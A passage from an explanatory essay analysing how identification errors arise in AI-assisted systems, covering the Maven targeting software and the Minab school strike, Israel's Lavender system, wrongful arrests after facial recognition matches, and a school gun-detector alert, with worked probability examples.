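By that arithmetic, a captain could defend shooting at something fairly unlikely to be a missile. But the formula assumes that waiting would not help, and on Vincennes a short wait would have helped. American intelligence held that an F-14 would have to come within 2 miles to drop bombs. The airliner was flying at 383 knots, or about 6.4 miles a minute, so at the moment of launch it was about 75 seconds from that range. Rogers also feared guided missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, so he may have felt that he had no time at all, but checking the altitude on the console would have taken only a few seconds.

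The Patriot crew's choice was harder because a real anti-radiation missile would have reached them within a minute. They thought they had no time for the longer look that could have saved the Tornado. Switching off the radar might have protected the battery from such a missile, but would also have left it unable to detect ballistic missiles.

Some of the most useful checks were possible well before anyone had to decide whether to fire. The army could have narrowed Patriot's criteria to Iraqi weapons and loaded the mode 1 codes. Gettysburg's crew could have challenged a jet whose position they knew and noticed that no reply appeared. After the Vincennes incident, Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a setting that kept the IFF device's listening distance on the selected aircraft, so that a hurried operator would not have to remember to move it.

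## Ground targeting with AI decision support

The crews in the air-defence cases had seconds or minutes to identify an aircraft. Planners who choose buildings to bomb often have years, because buildings don't move. But a building's use can change, so an identification that was right when an analyst made it may be wrong by the time a missile arrives.

### How Maven assembles a proposed target

The main American system for planning such strikes is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. As a decision support system, the Maven Smart System gives people information and recommendations and leaves the decision to them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, it combines more than 150 data inputs.

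Inputs to AI decision support include detections from drone and satellite images and entries in intelligence databases. They can also include intercepted messages and informants' reports. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations. Each location has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date.

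Software can group these inputs by place and time. Suppose a satellite image produces the detection "launcher 0.91" beside a building that the database lists as a barracks, and someone intercepts a military radio call from the same street. The link between the three is a guess that somebody has to check, even if together they look like a strong case, because the radio may have been in a passing car.

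Detections and database entries tend to go wrong in different ways. A detection from this morning's video is recent but shows only that something resembles a target. A database entry may rest on careful work by several analysts and still be ten years old. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the US military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from lists that Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades.

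Once the candidates are in Maven, the software can suggest targets, give their coordinates, rank them by importance and help staff choose weapons. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then review the proposals. A three-star commander, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive, usually gives final approval.

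People can be involved at every stage without anyone identifying the target again. A lawyer who reads "naval facility" considers whether the law allows an attack on one, and a weapons specialist considers which missile would destroy it. Both can do their jobs well without asking whether the building is still a naval facility.

### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old and cover only its image detection. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had tested the system in exercises, correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. In snow, Maven's figure fell to about 30%.

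Those percentages do not include how often Maven labelled something else a tank, so they are not enough to calculate what share of its "tank" labels were right. Image classifiers have also improved much since then. No later accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public, and the detailed press accounts of the Minab strike do not include one. Even perfect accuracy in recognising tanks would not show how many entries in the target database were out of date.

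### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Teachers were telephoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The exact time of the attack is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, but one father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first explosion threw him backwards. His sons, aged 7 and 8, were killed.

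The Los Angeles Times puts the death toll from the school strike in Iran at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show when that changed.

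| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The future school and the base are in one compound |
| 2015–2016 | A wall separates the school from the base, and the school gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US analyst records changes at the site |
| 2026 | The US target database still lists a Revolutionary Guard facility |

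The analyst's note never reached the people who chose targets. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the analyst entered it in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official database. Other people reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database either.

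That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on staff to type in changes. The Pentagon has been replacing it with a more automated one called MARS, but the project is years late. In 2020 Congress's audit office said that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Under US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for targets and for sites that forces must not attack.

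Old photographs explain only part of the error. Targeting officials reportedly used images that nobody had updated for seven years, which would date them to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the football pitch were already there by then. Albergotti calls the changes subtle and argues that a reviewer would have had little reason to doubt the listing without comparing old and new images. That may be true of the wall, but a reviewer trying to work out what the building was now would probably have wondered about a football pitch and painted walls, while someone checking only that it was still standing could easily have missed them.

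Early reports differed on what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told The Washington Post that the building had been on the list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby. Later accounts from people close to the investigation agree that the list entry described a naval facility.

### Missed chances to check the listing

*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) cites sources who say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply enough targets for the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

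Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan. A warning that appears on a large share of the list is easy to dismiss because it does not show which of the old entries are wrong, but those entries still need checking. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. This made some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but it left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified.

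Time was short because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Updating several thousand targets in North Korea, an effort that began in 2017, had taken more than a year, so nobody could have done the same in the last days of February. But a quicker check was possible. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each site with a recent image and a public map, checking 1,000 sites would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Some sites would have needed longer, but a school with a football pitch would have been among the easier ones to notice.

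US doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether Centcom used this procedure.

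The Pentagon had also cut the teams that looked for civilians near targets, which it had built up after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites ProPublica's reporting that about 200 people once worked on preventing and assessing civilian harm, and that the Trump administration eliminated around 90% of that work. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts.

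None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because Centcom had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were never compulsory, but they had become routine. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists them among the improvements US forces had made in recent years, along with using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is lawful before approving a strike. A reviewer who mapped the civilian buildings around the base would have had a good chance of finding the school, although the officials could not say whether that would have stopped the attack.

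### What part Maven played

The reported failure was that nobody had rechecked an old identification of the school as a military site. People had listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier, and Centcom's staff fed that entry into Maven with many others. The site then became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The software seems to have influenced how early the building was struck, but the belief that it was military came from the database. No published evidence shows that a classifier mislabelled the school.

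Maven may still have contributed to the error. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they thought it would. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error.

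If Maven had no check for stale entries, an entry was as likely to be unflagged for a school as for a barracks. The missing flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and did not help distinguish the two. A planner who thought the software did check would have taken the missing flag as reassurance that the entry was current. The crew of USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake when they read too much into a missing IFF reply because they thought the equipment was working.

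Palantir's answer addresses its contract but leaves open whether the company or Centcom made the software's limits clear to its users. Two people familiar with the contracts said that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contractual terms. After the strike, Palantir added functions that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with this work said the functions had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many.

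The first reports blamed human analysts rather than AI. Albergotti's report in March attributed this view to former officials and people familiar with the campaign. Later accounts also blame over-reliance on AI. Both explanations could be true, because analysts could have left the entry uncorrected while other staff assumed that the software would catch the error.

### The unreleased investigation

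Almost everything known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously. An initial military review ended on 6 March, and Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered a full investigation the next day, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that preliminary findings held the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. A general from outside Centcom led the full investigation and submitted findings in April.

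By early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay since April was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Another of Cohen's sources said the investigation and the review could have run at the same time.

The Pentagon had not released the report by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress had draft defence bills that sought its release, and the House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the armed services committee. That deadline might have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is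 incomplete. A later section covers the legal conclusions a United Nations mission has reached about the strike.

### Lavender in Gaza

The dispute in Minab was about what a building was, and Israel's Lavender system raised the same question about people. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of the system in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

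By their account, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to rate each from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members and used to find similar features in others, such as being in a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

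About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's selections and found the system 90% accurate in identifying ties to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the system's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

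The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently.

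Part of the disagreement may be about words, since software that cross-references sources can also rank people. The denial that any such prediction takes place is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool that found new suspects by their similarity to known ones. He also said intelligence officers made the decisions.

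Later reporting disputes that a 20-second glance was the only safeguard. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that the rules had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. If officers followed that rule, a high score alone was not enough. But the same report included a soldier's account of attacks with no such support, so practice may have differed between units. The military has not published the records that would show how long reviews took or how often officers rejected a name.

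### What "90% accurate" could mean

Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were militants. The phrase "90% accurate" could then describe very different systems.

| Possible meaning | What follows |
|---|---|
| 90% of the people marked are militants | Of 37,000 marked, 3,700 are not |
| The system marks 90% of militants | It finds 27,000, but the number of civilians marked could be anything |
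| 90% of all 2.3 million people are in the right category | 230,000 are in the wrong one; marking nobody would score 98.7% |
| The system marks 90% of militants and clears 90% of everyone else | It marks 27,000 militants and 227,000 other people |

The officers' description of the sample fits the first meaning, positive predictive value. This measure is the most useful of the four for someone about to approve a target, and the most favourable to the system. If the sample held 300 names and 270 were right, the true share of correct names could plausibly lie between about 86% and 93%. Among 37,000 names, that would mean roughly 2,600 to 5,100 mistakes.

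The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A tie to Hamas is a broader category than membership of its armed wing, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. One source said that the developers had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry in the training data. If the checkers used the same broad definition, they would have marked the system as correct when it mistook such employees for members of the armed wing. They may also have used the same phone records as the software, in which case the figure measured how often they and the software interpreted those records the same way.

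An accuracy figure from one day may not hold the next. Officers told Abraham that the number of targets rose and fell with the score they required. Suppose 95% of the 10,000 highest-scoring people were militants but only 70% of the next 27,000. A sample from the first group would put accuracy at 95%, but only 77% of the whole list would be militants.

The percentage also leaves out the last step, finding the person. If a marked man had given his phone to his brother, a correct entry on the list could lead to an attack on the wrong man. Checking that the target was male would not catch this or any other error about a man. Even a correct identification does not show who else was in the house.

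### The case for targeting software

Supporters of such systems argue that they can compare more sources than a person can, and faster. In Minab, for example, information about the school was public, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have prevented the strike, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Some targeting experts want software to check every entry against public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a similar effort that uses AI agents.

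A check of this kind could be useful without being very accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fixed targets have become schools, clinics or homes. If the software catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it will send about 58 entries for review. Only 14% of those flags will be right, which would be very poor for a system that proposed targets. But here a false alarm takes an analyst only a few minutes to review, and a correct flag may prevent a strike on a school. The two changed sites that the software missed would still be on the list, so planners could not treat an unflagged entry as verified.

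There is good evidence that the software saves time. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and related tools, could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In Bloomberg's 2024 report, one user said he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

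The last figure also shows the risk. At 30 targets an hour, he had two minutes for each, and at 80 he had 45 seconds. A force can use the time it saves to check targets or to strike more of them. If 1% of 300 targets are misidentified, there are three mistakes. If the force halves that error rate but strikes 1,000 targets, there are five mistakes.

There is much less evidence that the systems reduce mistaken strikes. In May 2026, Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions (Hernandez, 2026, *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school*). The number of active investigations does not show how often strikes were mistaken. Cooper also said that the Pentagon had not looked into a *New York Times* report of damage to 22 schools during the war, though damage alone would not show that anyone had misidentified a target.

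Palantir's new checks could provide better evidence if the Pentagon ran them on old target lists containing sites whose use is known to have changed, then published how many of those sites they caught and how many accurate entries they wrongly flagged. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told The Washington Post the biggest challenge was supplying such software with current and accurate data. Commanders would also have to act on the flags, since earlier warnings about old intelligence in Iran went unheeded.

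## Facial recognition matches and wrongful arrests

Wrongful arrests are easier to trace than mistakes on military strike lists, because the person arrested can sue and their lawyers can obtain the police notes and the warrant application. Armed forces publish little about how a wrong target gets onto a strike list.

### From a camera image to an arrest

A search usually starts with a frame from a security camera, called the probe image. An analyst, often at another agency, runs it against a database of police photographs and sometimes driving licence photographs. The software returns a list of candidates. The analyst compares the faces, chooses one candidate or none, and sends any chosen name to the detective.

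The detective may then show a witness a photo lineup, which mixes the candidate's picture with pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. To get an arrest warrant, the detective gives a judge a sworn statement. The judge must find probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed the crime.

| Step | What the police have learned | How their records may describe the person |
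|---|---|---|
| Search | These are the most similar faces in the database | Possible candidates |
| Analyst's choice | An analyst thinks one face is the best of them | Possible match |
| Message to the detective | Nothing new | "93% match", the suspect |
| Photo lineup | A witness chose this face out of six | Suspect identified |
| Warrant | A judge accepted the detective's account | Wanted person |

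The wording changes most at the third step, even though the police learn nothing new there. A detective who sees a list of 20 faces can tell that at least 19 are wrong. When the analyst passes on only one name with a percentage, the detective does not see the other 19 and may mistake the percentage for a probability.

### Robert Dillon

In August 2024 a deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Most of the public information about the investigation comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that Nicholas Warren and other lawyers filed for him in federal court. It quotes police records, but it is one side's account, and the lawyers label several points as their belief.

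Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man twice asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave the restaurant with him. He left after she called her mother. The next morning an officer viewed the security footage and photographed the screen with his phone. The man's face in the photos is partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that an analyst ran the facial recognition search with these photos, or others just as poor, although the police had access to the video.

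The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. On 15 December, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied. According to O'Connell's notes, the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". The lawyers believe that Walters did not warn O'Connell that the match was only a lead, or tell him how many other candidates the search had returned.

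O'Connell called Dillon that afternoon. By Dillon's account, the officer said he had compared the video with Dillon's police photograph and was convinced. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had only passed the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He offered to cooperate. He then called two police departments, including O'Connell's own, and staff at both told him the call sounded like a hoax or a scam.

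In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night but was too busy to hear everything the man said to the girl. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The police never showed the girl any photographs. An analyst searched number plate records for Dillon's two vehicles and found no record of either in the county from the day before the crime to the day after.

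The absence of Dillon's plates from the reader records is weak evidence against the match, because the readers do not cover every road and he could have travelled in another car. The manager's description is stronger evidence against it. She told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, which someone living 300 miles away could hardly be. Relying on her memory to identify the man also means accepting that he was probably local.

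The case file has no entries for six months after 19 January. On 31 July O'Connell applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The table lists what Dillon's lawyers allege about the application.

| What O'Connell allegedly knew | What the application allegedly told the judge |
|---|---|
| The suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon lived 300 miles away | Neither fact |
| Plate readers had not recorded either vehicle in the county | Nothing about the search |
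| Dillon had denied the crime and described his scar | Nothing about the call |
| The manager had been busy and had not heard everything | She gave a description similar to the victim's |
| The manager saw the photographs singly, then all together | The lineup was "sequential" |
| Department policy treated face matches as leads only | The search gave a "93% match" |

The application also noted that the manager had picked the same man as the software, as though the two results confirmed each other.

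Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to proceed. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to discuss a pending case, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). Before the lawsuit, police argued that the arrest did not depend on the software alone because two witnesses had picked Dillon's photograph, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The complaint describes only one such witness. The Biometric Update article also quotes the Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, who said that if an officer offered him a facial recognition hit as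 probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

It is not clear which software gave the 93% score, and nobody can interpret the score without knowing the algorithm. The original *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, attributed the match to FACES, a face database that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for agencies across Florida, and included that county's sheriff among the defendants. The July version removes the sheriff as a defendant and no longer attributes the match to FACES.

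Dillon is seeking damages and a court order requiring written policies and training. No ruling on his allegations or formal answer from any defendant appears to be public.

### How a lookalike taints a lineup

The manager may have been sincere. In an ordinary lineup, detectives usually suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance, such as a tip or a stolen phone in his flat. If he is innocent, he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a witness will pick him only by bad luck. A face search, however, selects a suspect because he looks like the culprit, just as a fingerprint search selected Brandon Mayfield because his print was similar. Police then typically choose fillers who resemble the suspect, rather than matching them to the culprit directly, so his picture is likely to be the closest of the six to the face the witness remembers.

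A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup, and picks somebody 48% of the time when he is not. If those mistaken picks are spread evenly across six photos, an innocent suspect has an 8% chance of being picked, so the witness's choice has a likelihood ratio of 60 / 8, or 7.5. If the innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that the witness picks him 45% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the lineup adds almost nothing to the evidence from the facial recognition search.

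The witness's confidence does not confirm the match, because a face that closely fits a memory feels familiar even if it belongs to someone else. Seeing the photograph can also alter the memory. A witness who picks the same man again in court may be recognising him from the lineup photograph.

Dillon's lawyers count 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photographs. In two others, the arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer confirmed the match by eye.

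Detectives could reduce the bias by choosing fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the candidate does. A better safeguard is to look first for evidence unconnected with the face. The man in the McDonald's did not order at the counter, so he seems to have ordered by phone or online. The lawyers believe the police never asked the restaurant for the order records, which might have led to a name without a face comparison.

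### Other failed checks

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. It was the first wrongful arrest based on a facial recognition match to become widely known in the United States. The software had returned an old driving licence photograph of him as a possible match. Detectives then showed a lineup to a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the surveillance video, so she could only compare his photograph with the same footage that the software had used.

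On 2 April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, discovered that a car he had bought in a supermarket car park was stolen. San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that an investigator ran a facial recognition search using an image from the car park's cameras and the seller's fake identity card. The search returned Jalil Richardson, who lives nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85% match", and the buyer picked him from a lineup. Richardson was jailed before anyone checked where he had been at the time of the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and about 50 in Florida, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*. His timecards showed that he had been at work in North Carolina when the sale took place, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

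According to Action News Jax, the sheriff's office responded that face recognition was "one tool, but certainly not the only tool" in the case, and that the buyer had identified Richardson again at a hearing. Prosecutors said the match and two eyewitness identifications had established probable cause. If the hearing identification was one of those two, it added little evidence, because the buyer had already chosen Richardson's photograph.

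In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link her to a woman who had taken money from banks with a false military identity card. Fargo detectives did not interview her until December. By then, her lawyer had obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee, some 1,200 miles away, at the time of the frauds. A telephone call in July might have led police to the same records. She was freed on Christmas Eve.

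In a British case, officers compared the faces themselves and still arrested the wrong man. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. *The Guardian* reported that they held him for nearly ten hours, and that he thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him. His photograph was in the database because of an earlier arrest, which was also mistaken. Thames Valley Police said that officers had made their own visual assessment after the software's match. But the match may have swayed them, as labels swayed the volunteers in the face-matching experiment.

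A correct face match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a Jacksonville case in which someone sent photographs of another man during an undercover operation against people soliciting children online. The software correctly identified the man in the photographs, and a deputy arrested him, although the match did not show who had sent the messages, which was what the police needed to know.

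### "Investigative lead only"

Police forces generally tell officers that a face match is not enough for an arrest. The report Detroit detectives received about Robert Williams carried a warning in bold capitals that it was "an investigative lead only", not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest. Jacksonville Beach's policy calls the results of FACES searches "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to act on the department's own determination of identity, "not solely" on the search.

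Officers made the arrests anyway, perhaps partly because of the wording. "Not solely" forbids an arrest based on the match alone, but an officer who adds a photo lineup can believe that he has complied. Dillon's lawyers argue that O'Connell did this. The policy did not specify which evidence counts as independent, or whether he should tell the judge about evidence against the match.

The warning can also be lost when one agency uses another's system. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office insists that results from its system are "never 'matches'", yet Walters and O'Connell used that word. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that 221 agencies use the Pinellas database, so its operators have little control over how each agency describes a result.

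These failures go beyond a few famous cases. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face matches without other evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. Officers who ignore the warning may face few consequences. Webster-Bass (2026) reports in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* that prosecutors kept the deputy in the Jacksonville undercover case off their list of officers with doubtful credibility because the list is generally for dishonesty, not mistakes.

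None of this proves that the disclaimer is useless, because any bad arrests it prevented would not have made the news. No published experiment appears to have compared what officers do with and without it. The experiment with the delayed map of friendly positions suggests that a warning alone may not help. A police force could test this by giving detectives the same invented case file, with the disclaimer included for only half of them, and comparing how many in each group ask for a warrant.

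Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup. This rule is easier to enforce than one that calls a match an "investigative lead", because a supervisor can check the case file for a third piece of evidence. Under the second rule, each officer decides how much more evidence is enough.

### The case for face searches

Police value facial recognition because it can produce a name when they have only a picture. In 2019 James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, reported that detectives had requested 7,024 searches in 2018. These produced 1,851 possible matches and led to 998 arrests. Many of those crimes might otherwise have gone unsolved, though the figures do not show how many of the people arrested were guilty.

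Results from live cameras are better documented. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 from about 2,000 alerts, 10 of which were wrong. Nearly all the alerts in the Western Australian trial were also right. These results don't show how reliable searches like the one that led to Dillon are. A live system compares a fresh image with a short list of wanted people, and the person is present and can show an identity card. In Dillon's case the image was a photograph of a screen, and eight months passed between the match and the arrest.

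Defenders can also point out that police arrested innocent people because of mistaken witnesses long before they had facial recognition software. A search can also clear someone. Andrew Conlyn, another Fort Myers man, was facing trial over a fatal car crash when his lawyers used Clearview AI to find a passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat. Prosecutors dropped the case. The search only had to find a witness, whose account could then be tested without relying on the face match.

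### Why the known cases give no error rate

ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition* gives the same count as Dillon's lawyers, 15, while News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) gives more than two dozen. Counting is difficult partly because it is unclear whom to include. Dillon's lawyers describe Willie Lynch's arrest as wrongful. Jacksonville police arrested him over a drug sale in 2015 after a low-confidence match. Lynch maintained that the software had picked the wrong man, but a jury convicted him. In the undercover case, the software recognised the man correctly, but he was certainly innocent.

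The known cases are also an unusual sample. Dillon, Richardson and Lipps all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, which made their innocence easier to prove. Someone who lives three streets away and was home alone that night has no timecard to prove he was elsewhere. He may plead guilty to a lesser charge and never learn that a face search led the police to him. Cases can also take years to become public. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis and Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in 2021, but the press did not report their cases until 2025 and 2026, so any count for the last few years is probably too low.

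Calculating an error rate would also require the number of arrests that followed face searches, and no national figure exists. The number of searches cannot be used instead, because most searches do not lead to an arrest. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to Dillon's original complaint.

Suppose, for illustration, that American police made 70,000 arrests after face searches over seven years. If the 15 known wrongful arrests were the only ones, the rate would be about one in 4,700. If only one wrongful arrest in 50 became public, there would have been 750, or about one in 93. The 15 known cases are equally compatible with both rates.

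To measure the rate of wrongful arrests, a police force would have to draw a random sample of arrests that followed a facial recognition search, including those that ended in guilty pleas, and have someone outside the case look for evidence that did not depend on the suspect's face. Jacksonville has not done this. After Richardson's release, Action News Jax asked the sheriff's office how many other cases had collapsed because of inaccurate matches, and the office said it was working on an answer. Prosecutors later told Action News Jax that they had found two cases in which the software helped identify the wrong person as a suspect, Richardson's and Dillon's, both of which had already been in the news.

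## Alerts from gun detectors, gunshot sensors and number plate readers

Robert Dillon was arrested eight months after his face match, but an alert from a gun detector, gunshot sensor or number plate reader can bring armed officers to someone within minutes. Those officers often know only what a colleague or dispatcher has told them, and have to trust that someone else has checked it.

### Kenwood High School

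On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, waiting for a lift home from football practice. Allen had a packet of Doritos. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, was scanning the school's security cameras for guns and flagged the object in his hand. The boys say in their lawsuit that the alert had a score of 90%.

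The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time. That comes from the lawsuit, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it |
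| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Officers pointed guns at the boys, handcuffed them and searched them, about 17 minutes after the officials had cancelled the alert.

Omnilert's staff had looked at the image first. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that it "closely resembled a gun being held", so they "verified" it and forwarded it to the district. Their check consisted only of looking again at the image that had triggered the alert. The three officials who looked at it next caught the mistake within two minutes.

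The principal, Kate Smith, did not know that the alert had been cancelled. The district sends alerts and cancellations to principals "for awareness purposes", while its central safety office decides whether to call the police. The Baltimore Banner describes the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Smith opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation notice. She told investigators that she noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

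According to the lawsuit, Smith sent a screenshot of the alert to the school's police officer, who forwarded it. A screenshot of the original alert would not show a later cancellation. The report also became more definite as it was passed on, and the first officer to arrive was responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports the lawsuit's account that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. However, ten people in their department had received the alert, and one police officer had helped to cancel it.

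A cancellation has to reach everyone who might act on the alert. Omnilert says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. Even if that is true, it left out anyone who learned of the alert second-hand, including the officers on their way to the school.

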